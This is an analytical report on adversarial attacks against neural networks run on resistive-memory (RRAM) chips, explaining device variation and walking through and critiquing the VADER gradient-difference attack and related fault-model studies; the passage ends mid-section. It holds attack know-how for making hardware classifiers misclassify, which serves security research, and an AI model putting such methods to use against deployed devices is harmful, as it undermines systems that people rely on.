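# Adversarial attacks that exploit device variation in resistive-memory (RRAM) neural networks

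## How resistive memory runs a neural network, and how its errors arise

Resistive memory (RRAM or ReRAM) stores information as the electrical resistance of tiny cells, which many engineers call memristors. A chip can use these cells as plain storage, or it can store a neural network's weights in them and do the arithmetic inside the memory. A conventional processor uses much of its time and energy moving weights to and from memory. RRAM avoids most of that traffic, which makes it attractive for small devices that have to recognise images or speech on the spot.

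No RRAM cell holds exactly the value programmed into it, so every chip computes a slightly different network from the one its designers trained. Engineers have long treated this device variation as a reliability problem. Since 2021, a few research groups have also treated it as a security problem. They have shown in simulation that an attacker who knows where a chip deviates can make it misclassify by choosing particular inputs or altering a few stored weights. Other groups argue that the same deviations make a network harder to attack. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel et al., November 2024) stated that nobody had verified either line of work on real hardware. Its own experiments tested the protective effect on a chip made of phase-change memory, a related technology.

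### The cell and the crossbar

An RRAM cell is a thin layer of metal oxide between two electrodes. *OTTER* (Chen, Storelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent research chip whose cells use a 7-nanometre layer of tantalum oxide. An initial treatment called forming creates a conductive filament in the oxide, made up of defects such as missing oxygen atoms. Later voltage pulses move the defects. A SET pulse raises the cell's conductance (the reciprocal of its resistance, measured in siemens) and a RESET pulse lowers it.

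Each cell usually sits in series with a transistor, which limits the current during forming and SET and blocks stray currents through neighbouring cells. The transistor can also cause errors because it takes up part of the voltage meant for the cell during RESET. When Chen and colleagues used a small transistor for both SET and RESET at their highest SET setting, RESET failed in the vast majority of cycles and the cell stayed in its high-conductance state.

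A crossbar arranges the cells in a grid. The row wires carry input voltages, and the column wires collect currents. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that meet on a column wire add up. The current in column $j$ is therefore

$$I_j = \sum_i V_i \, G_{ij}$$

or, for all columns together, $I = V \cdot G$. This is the multiplication of a vector by a matrix, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's running time, and the crossbar performs it in one step.

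For example, a column might have two cells, one of 50 microsiemens (µS) that receives 0.2 volts and one of 20 µS that receives 0.1 volts. The first cell contributes 10 microamperes and the second 2, so the column delivers 12. If the first cell's conductance is actually 55 µS, 10% too high, the column delivers 13 microamperes, an error of 1. If that cell received 0.1 volts instead, the error would be only 0.5 microamperes. The harm from a cell's error therefore depends on the input, and the attacks on these chips rely on this.

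### Signed weights from pairs of cells

Conductance cannot be negative, whereas the weights of a network can. Most designs therefore store each weight as the difference between two cells, and drive the two with opposite voltages or subtract their currents afterwards. Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, give one common rule for choosing the two conductances:

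$$G_\pm = \frac{G_{\text{off}} + G_{\text{on}}}{2} \pm \frac{G_{\text{on}} - G_{\text{off}}}{2\,\max|w|}\, w$$

Here $G_{\text{off}}$ and $G_{\text{on}}$ are the lowest and highest conductances a cell can reach, $w$ is the weight, and $\max|w|$ is the largest absolute weight in the set. If cells range from 10 to 90 µS and weights range from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.5 becomes a pair of cells at 70 and 30 µS, and a weight of zero becomes two cells at 50 µS. If the first cell of the 70/30 pair sticks at 10 µS, the difference between the two cells changes from +40 to −20 µS, and the weight changes sign, from 0.5 to −0.25.

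Other designs leave one cell of each pair at its minimum. *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (Wan, Kubendran and colleagues, 2022) describes one such chip, NeuRRAM, which has three million cells. *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator* (Shang, Jung and colleagues, 2022) works through the effects of a fault in this arrangement. The weight may be positive or negative, either cell may fail, and the failed cell may stick at its maximum or its minimum, which makes eight cases. In two, the failed cell sticks at the minimum where it was supposed to be, so the weight does not change. In two others, the weight drops to zero. In the remaining four, the cell sticks at its maximum, which pushes the weight to full strength or shifts it by the full range, often past zero. A count of stuck cells therefore overstates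 the number of wrong weights, and a fault model that assumes one cell per weight will mispredict the errors on a chip that uses two.

### Errors that last and errors that do not

How long an error lasts matters most to an attacker. An error that recurs at every reading can be recorded in a variation map, which shows the attacker which cells deviate and by how much. The map can describe errors that change between readings only as a statistical spread.

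Programming error is a lasting error. To store a weight, the chip's controller alternately pulses and reads the cell until its conductance falls within an acceptance range around the target. On NeuRRAM, Wan and colleagues set that range at 1 µS either side of the target, and 99% of cells reached it before the procedure timed out. Most of the error arose within a second after programming, as the conductances relaxed with a standard deviation of 2.8 µS on average and about 4 µS at worst, close to 10% of the maximum conductance. Three rounds of reprogramming the cells that had drifted off target reduced the spread to about 2 µS. *HARP* (2026), a more recent paper on programming methods, draws on several published arrays and treats a spread of 5 to 10% of the maximum as representative of measured chips.

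Better cells have been made, at least in small numbers. Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*, programmed an IBM array with an error below 0.1 µS, using about 89 pulses per cell. Ten minutes later the spread had grown to 0.6 µS, still under 1% of the top of the conductance range. The array had only 32 cells, too few to show how often a large chip produces an outlier.

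The extreme case is a stuck cell, whose conductance stays at its highest or lowest value whatever pulse is applied. The rate of stuck cells varies with the manufacturing process. The review *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) quotes a yield of 99.8% for one process, which would leave about 1,843 defective cells in an array of 1,280 by 720, and a yield above 95% for another that covers a whole wafer. Joksas and colleagues simulated networks with 10% and 20% of their cells stuck. Those rates help make an effect visible, but they are well above the rates in new chips from the better processes. More faults accumulate as a chip ages.

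Drift, the gradual change in a cell's conductance after programming, falls between the fixed errors and the fleeting ones. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, set 3,456 cells to values between 16 and 100 µS and measured them again over three months. They found that 94.1% had moved by less than 3 µS after 8 days, and 90.7% after 90 days. They programmed the cells with weak RESET pulses only. The more usual method, which relies on SET, produced markedly more drift within hours. The direction of drift also differs between devices. Falcone and colleagues saw conductances fall by 0.7 µS on average in the first hour, whereas in the drift model in *VeRA+* (2026), a paper on compensating for drift, they rise with the logarithm of time.

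Use and heat also change the cells. *Characterization and Mitigation of ADC Noise by Reference Tuning in RRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory* (2025) reports that repeated reading tends to push high-resistance cells towards low resistance. Shang and colleagues point to a strong link between temperature and both conductance variation and fault rate, with more faults in the hot middle of a stacked chip. But Falcone and colleagues cite less than 4% drift after 72 hours at 85 °C for cells similar to theirs. An attacker's map of a chip's variation therefore becomes less accurate over time, faster on some chips than on others.

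Read noise changes each time a cell is read. Much of it is random telegraph noise, in which the current jumps between levels as defects in the oxide capture and release charge. *Compact and Energy-Efficient Memristive Spiking Neuromorphic Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Tasks* (2026) describes how its relative size depends on the cell's conductance in hafnium-oxide cells. Falcone and colleagues cite a range of 0.2 to 2% of the target value for their type of device. That is small compared with the relaxation on NeuRRAM, but an attacker can reduce it only by averaging many readings.

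The wiring and surrounding circuits add errors that don't come from any single cell. Wires have resistance, so cells far from the voltage source receive less than the full input voltage, and the loss grows with the total current. In simulations by Falcone and colleagues, this voltage drop was the main source of error in a 256 by 256 array, but in a 64 by 64 array the limited precision of the converters and, later, relaxation mattered more. Cells also depart from Ohm's law. *Design Space Exploration for ReRAM-based Architectures to Address Scaling Non-idealities* (2026) models their current as a hyperbolic sine of the voltage and adds leakage between cells. These effects are largely repeatable for a given chip and input, but they depend on the whole input, so a fixed list of conductance errors can't describe them. An attacker who wants to use them needs a model of the circuit or access to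 the chip.

### Why ordinary accuracy survives

A network with thousands of slightly wrong weights can still classify well, partly because independent errors tend to cancel. If each of the 256 cells in a column has an error of 2.8 µS (one standard deviation) and every row has the same voltage, the column's total error is about 45 µS, because the sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. If all 256 errors had the same sign, the total would be more than 700 µS. The classification also depends only on which output is largest, so an error that doesn't change the order of the outputs has no effect on it.

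In hardware-aware training, the designers add simulated device variation to the weights while the network is still in software, so that it learns weights that tolerate such errors. Joksas and colleagues, who call the method nonideality-aware training, set a different random 20% of cells to their lowest conductance at each training step. Wan and colleagues added random noise with the distribution they had measured on their cells. In simulation, training with this noise raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, from 25.34% to 85.99%. The chip itself reached 83.67%, 2.32 points below the simulation, which had left out voltage drops and several other circuit effects. This gap is relevant to attack research because most of its results come from simulation.

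Cancellation protects a network against errors that are unrelated to the input. An attacker can make the errors add up instead by slightly raising the inputs to cells that read too high and lowering the inputs to cells that read too low. In the column of 256 cells, if the errors follow a normal distribution, changing each row's input by 0.01 volts in this way would shift the current by about 5.7 microamperes through the errors alone. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically shift it by about 0.45 microamperes. Real networks have many layers, and their trained weights respond to the same change far more strongly than the errors do, so this calculation shows only that such an attack is possible in principle.

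### Adversarial examples

The general form of such an attack is older than RRAM hardware and works on any processor. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, so that a network misclassifies it although a person would still recognise it. To find the alteration, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ with respect to the input. The loss measures how wrong the network is on image $x$ with correct label $y$ and weights $\theta$, and the gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as the pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

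$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right)$$

The operator $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. PGD reduces to FGSM when it takes a single full-sized step from the original image. Taking more steps makes it stronger than FGSM, and most of the RRAM papers use it as their baseline.

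Every attack needs a limit on how far it may change the image, since a large enough change would alter what the image shows. FGSM and the usual form of PGD cap the largest change to any one pixel (the $L_\infty$ norm) but may change every pixel. Another kind of limit caps the number of changed pixels (often written $L_0$) and leaves the size of each change nearly unrestricted. The RRAM attacks combine the two. *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from a PGD image and then alters up to ten further pixels, chosen by comparing the network's gradients with and without variation. Shang and colleagues also allow about ten, roughly 1% of an MNIST handwritten-digit image, and the basic version of their attack may turn a black pixel white. These attacks may change the image more than PGD alone, and a fair comparison has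 to account for that.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With an RRAM chip, a white-box attacker may know the reference model (the trained network in software), the deployed model (the network as one particular chip computes it), or both. Lv and colleagues give their attacker both. The attacker in the simulations of Joksas and colleagues has only the reference model and computes gradients as if the chip were perfect. Both attacks count as white-box, and much of the apparent conflict over whether variation helps or hinders an attacker stems from this difference.

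The standard defence in software is adversarial training, in which the designers attack the network throughout training and adjust the weights so that it classifies the attacked images correctly. Formally, they look for weights that minimise the average loss under the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

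Lv et al. and Shang et al. both attacked networks with this protection. Adversarial training varies the inputs and hardware-aware training varies the weights, so a network can have one kind of protection without the other. A network that resists adversarial images on perfect hardware may still misclassify them on a faulty chip.

### Three meanings of "attack success rate"

Papers in this field calculate attack success rate in different ways. Lv and colleagues divide the number of misclassified samples by the number evaluated. Shang and colleagues subtract the accuracy after the attack from the baseline accuracy. Lammie and colleagues discard every image that the network misclassifies without an attack, then count the errors among the rest.

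Suppose that a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and that after an attack it classifies only 300 of those 900 correctly and none of the other 100. The success rate is 70% by the first definition, 60 percentage points by the second and 67% by the third. The definitions diverge more when the attack is weak or the network is inaccurate. An attack that changes no answers scores 10% on this network by the first definition, and would score 50% on a network that was right half the time, while the other two definitions give zero in both cases. The first definition can therefore count device variation that only lowers ordinary accuracy as a successful attack. Under the second, the score can never exceed the accuracy before the attack. Lammie and colleagues tested their own measure on networks at various stages of training and found it largely independent of ordinary accuracy, except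 where that accuracy was below 25%. Readers can compare a paper's results with others without using any of these definitions if it reports the accuracy before the attack and the adversarial accuracy, which is the share of attacked inputs that the network still classifies correctly.

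## Choosing pixels by comparing the chip with its software model

An attacker who has both the reference model and a chip's variation map can compute two gradients for the same image, one for the reference model and one for the chip. If the gradients differ at a pixel, the chip's errors have changed how strongly the network responds to that pixel. VADER ("variation-oriented adversarial") uses this difference to choose which pixels to change.

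Lv, Li and three co-authors presented VADER at a chip-design conference in 2021. They reported in their abstract (SIGDA, *ASPDAC 2021 TOC*) that it succeeded more often than other attacks against several protected networks. Lv and colleagues described the full method in a 2023 journal paper, along with EFI, a companion attack that alters stored weights instead of images.

### The steps of the attack

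The attacker starts with an image, its correct label and the trained weights, and runs ordinary PGD to get a basic adversarial example. This example often fails against an adversarially trained network, so the rest of the method is meant to strengthen it. The attacker adds the deviations $\theta$ from the variation map to the weights $W$, which gives a software copy of the deployed model.

Let $J$ be the loss of the reference model and $J'$ the loss of the deployed model, both for the correct label. The attack uses the gradient difference

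$$g_d = g' - g, \qquad g = \nabla_x J, \quad g' = \nabla_x J'$$

and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute $g_d$ at the current image.
2. Add the pixel with the largest $g_d$ to a set $S$ of pixels that may change.
3. Move every pixel in $S$ by a fixed step in the direction of the sign of its $g_d$, leave all other pixels at their PGD values, and compute $g_d$ again.
4. Repeat step 3 until the deployed model misclassifies the image or its loss stops changing.
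5. If the deployed model still classifies the image correctly and $S$ holds fewer than ten pixels, go back to step 1.

In symbols, if $\delta$ is the change that VADER adds to the PGD image and $\eta$ is the step size, each pass through step 3 sets

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \delta_i + \eta \, \text{sign}(g_{d,i}) & \text{if } i \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Once a pixel is in $S$ it stays there, even if a later choice makes it useless.

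Reproducing the attack requires settling a few details. The stopping condition in the pseudocode would let the attack continue past ten pixels for as long as it kept failing, although the text makes the intended rule clear. Lv and colleagues also don't specify whether "largest" refers to the signed value of $g_d$ or its magnitude, or how to combine the three colour channels of a CIFAR-10 pixel. The pseudocode also doesn't prevent the attacker from selecting the same pixel twice, which would waste one of the ten selections.

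The update in step 3 follows $g_d$, whereas a conventional attack on the chip would follow $g'$. Since the difference of two gradients is the gradient of the difference, $g_d = \nabla_x (J' - J)$. VADER therefore increases the gap between the two losses, which can conflict with increasing the chip's loss.

### Why the difference depends on the deviations

Lv and colleagues justify their choice with a network of two layers. The first layer multiplies the input $x$ by weights $W_1$ and applies an activation function $f$, the second multiplies the result by $W_2$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss function:

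$$y_1 = W_1 x, \qquad y_2 = W_2 f(y_1), \qquad J = \mathcal{L}(y_2)$$

The chain rule gives the gradient by working backwards from the loss. With column vectors, and with $e = \partial \mathcal{L} / \partial y_2$ for the sensitivity of the loss to the outputs,

$$g = W_1^T \left( f'(y_1) \odot W_2^T e \right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. On the chip the weights are $W_1 + \theta_1$ and $W_2 + \theta_2$. The intermediate values shift as well, to $y_1'$ and $y_2'$, and the sensitivity becomes $e'$:

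$$g' = (W_1 + \theta_1)^T \left( f'(y_1') \odot (W_2 + \theta_2)^T e' \right)$$

Multiplying out $g'$ produces four products, one of which contains no deviation. To cancel it against $g$, Lv and colleagues assume that the variation barely changes the slopes of the activation function or the sensitivity of the loss, so that $f'(y_1') \approx f'(y_1)$ and $e' \approx e$. The other three products remain:

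$$g_d \approx W_1^T \left( f'(y_1') \odot \theta_2^T e' \right) + \theta_1^T \left( f'(y_1') \odot W_2^T e' \right) + \theta_1^T \left( f'(y_1') \odot \theta_2^T e' \right)$$

Each product contains $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ or both, so $g_d$ is zero on a chip without deviations. A pixel has a large $g_d$ if it feeds into deviating cells that strongly affect the loss. Lv and colleagues conclude that the pixel with the largest $g_d$ is best able to turn the chip's errors into a wrong answer.

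An invented example has one pixel, one active hidden unit and one output, with $W_1 = 0.80$, $\theta_1 = 0.05$, $W_2 = 0.50$, $\theta_2 = -0.02$ and a sensitivity of 1. The reference gradient is $0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.400$ and the deployed gradient is $0.85 \times 0.48 = 0.408$. The difference of 0.008 is the sum of −0.016 from the second layer's deviation, 0.025 from the first layer's, and −0.001 from the product of the two. The deviations partly cancel, and $g_d$ is only 2% of $g'$.

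The approximation drops the following term:

$$W_1^T \left( f'(y_1') \odot W_2^T e' - f'(y_1) \odot W_2^T e \right)$$

This term contains full weights and is not multiplied by any deviation, so it is small only if the activation slopes and the loss sensitivity stay the same. The common ReLU activation outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so its slope is either 0 or 1. If the hidden unit in the invented case also has a bias of −0.41 and the pixel has the value 0.5, the unit's input in software is −0.01, so the unit is off and the gradient is zero. On the chip the input is +0.015, so the unit is on and the gradient is 0.408. Now $g_d$ is also 0.408, about fifty times larger than before, even though the deviations are the same.

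Lv and colleagues defend the approximation by noting that their networks' hardware-aware training keeps the outputs of the two models nearly identical. That training rewards correct answers on a faulty chip, but it doesn't require the same hidden units to be active in both models, and a small change can switch a unit that is close to its threshold.

The assumption about the loss fails for another reason. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $e$ equals the network's predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others). If the chip misclassifies an image that the software classifies correctly, the two sets of probabilities differ, and so do $e$ and $e'$. The approximation may therefore hold at the start of an attack, but it can't hold once the attack causes such a misclassification.

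The size of the deviations also matters. Lv and colleagues reason that few weights deviate and that the deviations are small compared with the weights. But according to Shang and colleagues, the 2021 version of the attack set faulty weights to the largest or smallest value in their layer. A weight of 0.05 in a layer with a maximum of 1 could then become 1, a deviation nineteen times the size of the weight. Errors that large make it harder to assume that the intermediate values stay the same.

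None of this prevents the attack from running, because the algorithm subtracts two gradients that the attacker has computed exactly. It does weaken the explanation of which pixels the attack selects. Some pixels may stand out because a hidden unit has switched on or off, even if no cell they feed into deviates much.

### A linear example

A linear classifier avoids these complications because its gradient is its weights and the approximation is exact. In an example invented for this report, the classifier takes three pixels, with weights (0.50, −0.30, 0.20). On the chip, the cell for the third weight reads 0.06 too high, so the deviations are (0, 0, 0.06). The attacker wants to raise the score.

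| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference gradient $g$ | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Deployed gradient $g'$ | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.26 |
| Gradient difference $g_d$ | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

VADER selects pixel 3, the only one with a nonzero difference, but this pixel is the least effective of the three. Raising it by one unit increases the chip's score by 0.26. Raising pixel 1 by one unit would increase the score by 0.50, and lowering pixel 2 by one unit would increase it by 0.30.

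Pixel 3, however, is the best pixel for making the chip and the software disagree. If the score has to rise by 0.25 to change the classification, raising pixel 3 by one unit changes the chip's answer but not the software's, because the software's score rises by only 0.20. Raising pixel 1 by half a unit would change both answers. An attacker might want the disagreement, for instance to get an image past someone who checks it on the software model first. An attacker who only wants the chip to fail can use pixel 1, which needs only half as much change.

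Following the sign of the difference can also move a pixel in the wrong direction. If the third cell read 0.06 too low, its weight on the chip would be 0.14 and $g_d$ would be −0.06. An attacker who ranked pixels by magnitude would again select pixel 3, and the sign rule would lower it. Each unit of decrease would lower the chip's score by 0.14, away from the attacker's goal. It would lower the reference score by 0.20, so the gap between the two would still grow, as the method is designed to make it do.

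### When the gradient difference is a good guide

A small change $\delta_i$ to pixel $i$ changes the chip's loss by about $g'_i \delta_i$, which equals $(g_i + g_{d,i})\,\delta_i$. Among small changes of equal size, changes to the pixels with the largest $|g'_i|$ therefore do the most damage. Ranking pixels by $g_d$ instead can at best match this choice.

Ranking pixels by $g_d$ works better than ranking them by $g$, the gradient that an attacker without a variation map would use, if the deviations contribute more to the chip's gradient than the intended weights do. At any pixel where $|g_{d,i}|$ exceeds $|g_i|$, $g_d$ has the same sign as $g'$, so a small step in that direction raises the chip's loss. At other pixels, the signs may disagree, and a step can weaken the attack.

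This condition is hard to reconcile with the reason for using $g_d$. Lv and colleagues subtract $g$ from $g'$ because they expect the two to be almost identical, so that $g'$ alone could not be used to identify the pixels that are sensitive to variation. But if $g$ and $g'$ are almost identical, $g_d$ is a small part of $g'$ and a poor guide to the chip's loss. If $g$ is close to zero, $g_d$ is a good guide, but $g'$ is then nearly the same as $g_d$ and would work equally well.

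Adversarial training can push $g$ close to zero, at least on MNIST. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov et al., 2017) trained a digit classifier against PGD and then inspected its filters. The first layer had become a set of threshold units, which ignore any change to a pixel that stays below a certain brightness. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) put those thresholds at about 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black (0), so nearly all of the threshold units start switched off and have a gradient of zero. An attacker who may change only a few pixels, but by a large amount, therefore can't use the gradient to choose them.

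RRAM variation might restore that information. Apart from the threshold filters, the first layer of this network has only very small weights. The spread of a cell's conductance depends on the cell and its range and does not shrink in proportion to the stored weight. The error in a near-zero weight can therefore be larger than the weight itself, which would give the chip a slope where the software has almost none. Errors in the biases could have a similar effect, since the biases set the thresholds. Shang and colleagues note that the 2021 experiments applied faults to the biases as well as the weights.

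This would explain how VADER could beat an attack based on $g$ on MNIST. Comparing the sizes of $g$ and $g_d$ would test this explanation, but Lv and colleagues did not report them. Their network may also have behaved differently, since for adversarial training they cite the original paper on FGSM, the one-step attack, rather than Madry and colleagues.

The explanation is less convincing for CIFAR-10, where the gradients of adversarially trained networks remain informative. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) attacked four such networks using only their gradients, changing at most 20 pixels per image. The better of their two attack variants cut accuracy from 84.6–92.4% to 9.0–9.9%.

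VADER may take a pixel from black to white over many steps, and the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the loss after such a large change. Following the gap between the losses, $J' - J$, has some justification here. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so it is never negative, and the chip's loss $J'$ is at least as large as the gap. If the attacker raises the gap above $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, the chip gives the correct class a probability below one in ten. With ten classes, some other class must then have a higher probability, so the chip misclassifies the image. VADER can therefore succeed even if some of its early steps point the wrong way. Experiments are needed to show whether it succeeds more often than following $g'$.

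### Ordinary adversarial examples on the simulated chip

Lv and colleagues tested LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, and a wide residual network, a much larger image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Both networks had adversarial and hardware-aware training and used 8-bit weights. Lv and colleagues simulated the deployed models by modifying TensorFlow and adding variation from a published model of RRAM. They averaged their results over 10,000 randomly sampled images.

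Before testing VADER, they compared the reference and deployed models on clean images and on ordinary adversarial examples:

| Network and data | Model | Accuracy on clean images | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Reference (GPU) | 98.70% | 88.85% |
| LeNet, MNIST | Deployed (simulated RRAM) | 98.83% | 87.67% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | Reference (GPU) | 85.11% | 49.68% |
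| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | Deployed (simulated RRAM) | 91.13% | 30.90% |

Lv and colleagues concluded that variation does no harm in ordinary use but makes a network easier to attack. The MNIST figures support this only weakly. Adversarial accuracy fell by 1.18 percentage points (the paper's text gives 1.08, which doesn't match its table). With 10,000 images, sampling alone gives each of the two accuracies a standard error of about 0.3 points. Chips also differ from one another, so a drop this small could depend on the particular set of deviations simulated, and they do not report how many sets they used.

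The drop on CIFAR-10 is far larger, at 18.78 points, but the chip is also 6 points more accurate than the reference model on clean images. Random errors in the weights would not normally improve a network that much. More likely, the two models were trained differently. For example, only the deployed model may have gone through the final round of hardware-aware training. Different training could also explain the loss of robustness, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training classified 95.7% of clean images correctly and none of the images attacked with PGD. After adversarial training, the figures were 92.0% and 71.0%. Lv and colleagues' deployed model is more accurate on clean images and less robust than their reference model, as one would expect if its adversarial training had been weaker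 or had lost some of its effect. To isolate the effect of variation, they would have had to test the same trained weights with and without the deviations.

Lv and colleagues also do not state whether they computed the adversarial examples on the reference model and reused them on the chip, or computed a new set for each model. They give neither the limit $\varepsilon$ nor the number of PGD steps. They describe PGD as measuring distortion by the $L_1$ norm, the sum of all pixel changes, rather than the usual $L_\infty$ norm. Without these settings, readers cannot compare the 49.68% and 30.90% with results from other papers.

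### VADER's success rate and the PGD* control

VADER had a success rate of nearly 100% on both datasets and kept that rate when Lv and colleagues changed the distribution of the variation to represent other RRAM devices. *Security Threat to the Robustness of RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2022) also reported almost 100%, but this is not independent confirmation because three of its four authors also wrote the journal paper. Shang and colleagues re-tested the basic attack on another MNIST network and could not bring accuracy below 60.5%.

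VADER appears to add much more to PGD on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Under Lv and colleagues' definition of success, the adversarial accuracies in the table convert directly into success rates. If the examples in the table resemble those VADER started from, PGD alone had already succeeded on 12.33% of MNIST images and 69.10% of CIFAR-10 images on the simulated chip. VADER's extra pixels would then account for about 88 percentage points on MNIST and at most 31 on CIFAR-10. Lv and colleagues write that adversarial training resists PGD, and PGD's success rate on MNIST fits that claim much better than its rate on CIFAR-10.

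The researchers built a control called PGD\* to test whether VADER's advantage came from the variation map. PGD\* follows VADER's procedure but uses the reference gradient $g$ wherever VADER uses $g_d$, so it needs no information about the chip. It did slightly better than plain PGD and far worse than VADER. This rules out the simplest objection, that changing ten more pixels by any reasonable method would have been enough.

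VADER's advantage over PGD\* may have another explanation. An attacker who can compute $g_d$ must already have $g'$, the gradient of the deployed model, and could use that directly. Lv and colleagues did not test such an attack. A control would start from the same PGD images, change the same number of pixels with the same step size, and stop under the same conditions, but use $g'$ both to choose the pixels and to decide how to change them. If it also reached nearly 100%, VADER's advantage would come from attacking the weights that are actually on the chip, as any white-box attack on the deployed model does. The subtraction would be unnecessary, and $g_d$ would not have identified especially vulnerable pixels. If the control did clearly worse, that would be good evidence that the gradient difference itself helps. In theory, $g'$ is the better guide for small changes, so it is hard to assume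 that the control would do worse.

### What ten pixels can do without any variation

Many adversarially trained networks can't withstand large changes to ten pixels, because their training protects them against a different kind of attack, in which every pixel changes slightly. This makes a success rate near 100% less remarkable.

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) tested this on the digit classifier that Madry and colleagues had released. Its Pointwise Attack adds random black and white pixels until the network makes a mistake. It then restores the original pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration if the network still gets the image wrong. The attack needs only the network's answers, so zero gradients don't hinder it. The network misclassified half of the images after changes to 4 pixels or fewer, and its accuracy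 fell to 0% with 12 pixels. For an ordinary network without adversarial training, the median was 9 pixels, and it still classified 19% of images correctly after changes to 12. In this test, which involved no hardware errors, adversarial training had made the network more vulnerable to this kind of attack.

These results suggest another explanation for PGD\*'s failure on MNIST, where it has to find the right pixels from a gradient that may be zero almost everywhere. The failure may show only that this gradient is a bad way to choose pixels, so it is weak evidence of how well the network resists ten changed pixels in general. An attacker could have run the Pointwise Attack on the reference model, or on a copy of the deployed one, and perhaps come close to VADER's success rate.

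CIFAR-10 networks are somewhat harder to attack but still vulnerable. In Zhong and Liu's tests, networks with the same general kind of protection kept about 23 to 25% accuracy when the attacker could freely change 10 pixels, and 5.3 to 6.7% with 20 pixels. By Lv and colleagues' definition, the 10-pixel result is an attack success rate of 75 to 77%, without any device variation. VADER's attacker has more freedom than Zhong and Liu's 10-pixel attacker because it adds a PGD perturbation across the whole image as well as altering 10 pixels.

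The choice of algorithm also greatly affects the results of such tests. On the same four networks, with the same 20-pixel limit, an older method called SparseFool left 49.4 to 54.5% of images correctly classified, roughly eight times as many as the strongest combination of attacks that Zhong and Liu tried. A simple form of PGD adapted to sparse changes left 21.4 to 29.3%. Zhong and Liu found that attacks of this kind tend to get stuck on a poor set of pixels, so their own method keeps revising the set and sometimes restarts from a random one. PGD\* and VADER both add pixels one by one and never drop any. A weak result from PGD\* therefore doesn't show that an attacker without a variation map could do no better.

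### The size of the changes and what the software model registers

Lv and colleagues describe VADER's changes as too slight for people to notice, and support this with a few CIFAR-10 images in which they circle the altered pixels. But their algorithm sets no tight limit on how much each of those pixels may change, and when Shang and colleagues re-implemented it, the attacked digits had visible breaks in their strokes. Ten altered pixels are easier to miss in a colour photograph than in a white digit on a black background, so the CIFAR-10 examples don't show whether people would miss the changes in MNIST images. Lv and colleagues did not ask people to look for the changes and did not report their average size.

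Their best evidence that the attack depends on the chip's errors is a plot of feature maps, the intermediate patterns that a convolutional network computes from an image, at the last pooling layer of the MNIST network. VADER's images produced maps much like those for clean images in the reference model, but clearly different maps in the deployed model. One would expect this from an attack that raises the chip's loss relative to the software's, and it suggests that someone who tested the images on the software model would find nothing wrong.

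The plots cover only a few samples and leave out the deployed model's maps for clean images. Variation alone changes a chip's intermediate values somewhat, so without those maps readers can't tell how much of the difference VADER caused. Lv and colleagues could have measured the effect more directly by running all 10,000 of VADER's images through the reference model and reporting its accuracy. High accuracy there, combined with almost complete failure on the chip, would show an advantage of $g_d$ that an attack using $g'$ might not share.

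## Attacks built on stuck cells, conductance spread and reduced precision

VADER's success depends partly on how its simulations represent a faulty chip. Shang and colleagues describe the 2021 version as using one cell per weight and modeling only stuck values, whereas most chips use pairs of cells whose values are slightly off. In 2022 they therefore re-ran the gradient-difference attack with five other fault models that follow the devices and circuits more closely, keeping the 2021 model as a baseline. They also changed the algorithm to alter more pixels by smaller amounts.

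### The simulated attack

Shang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST using Madry and colleagues' adversarial training method, then added faults to its weights to imitate a chip. Their attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the correct labels, and in most tests also knows every fault. The attacker starts from PGD images, in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and may then set about ten pixels to any value between black and white. Shang and colleagues generated 20 random fault patterns for each setting and used 500 test images.

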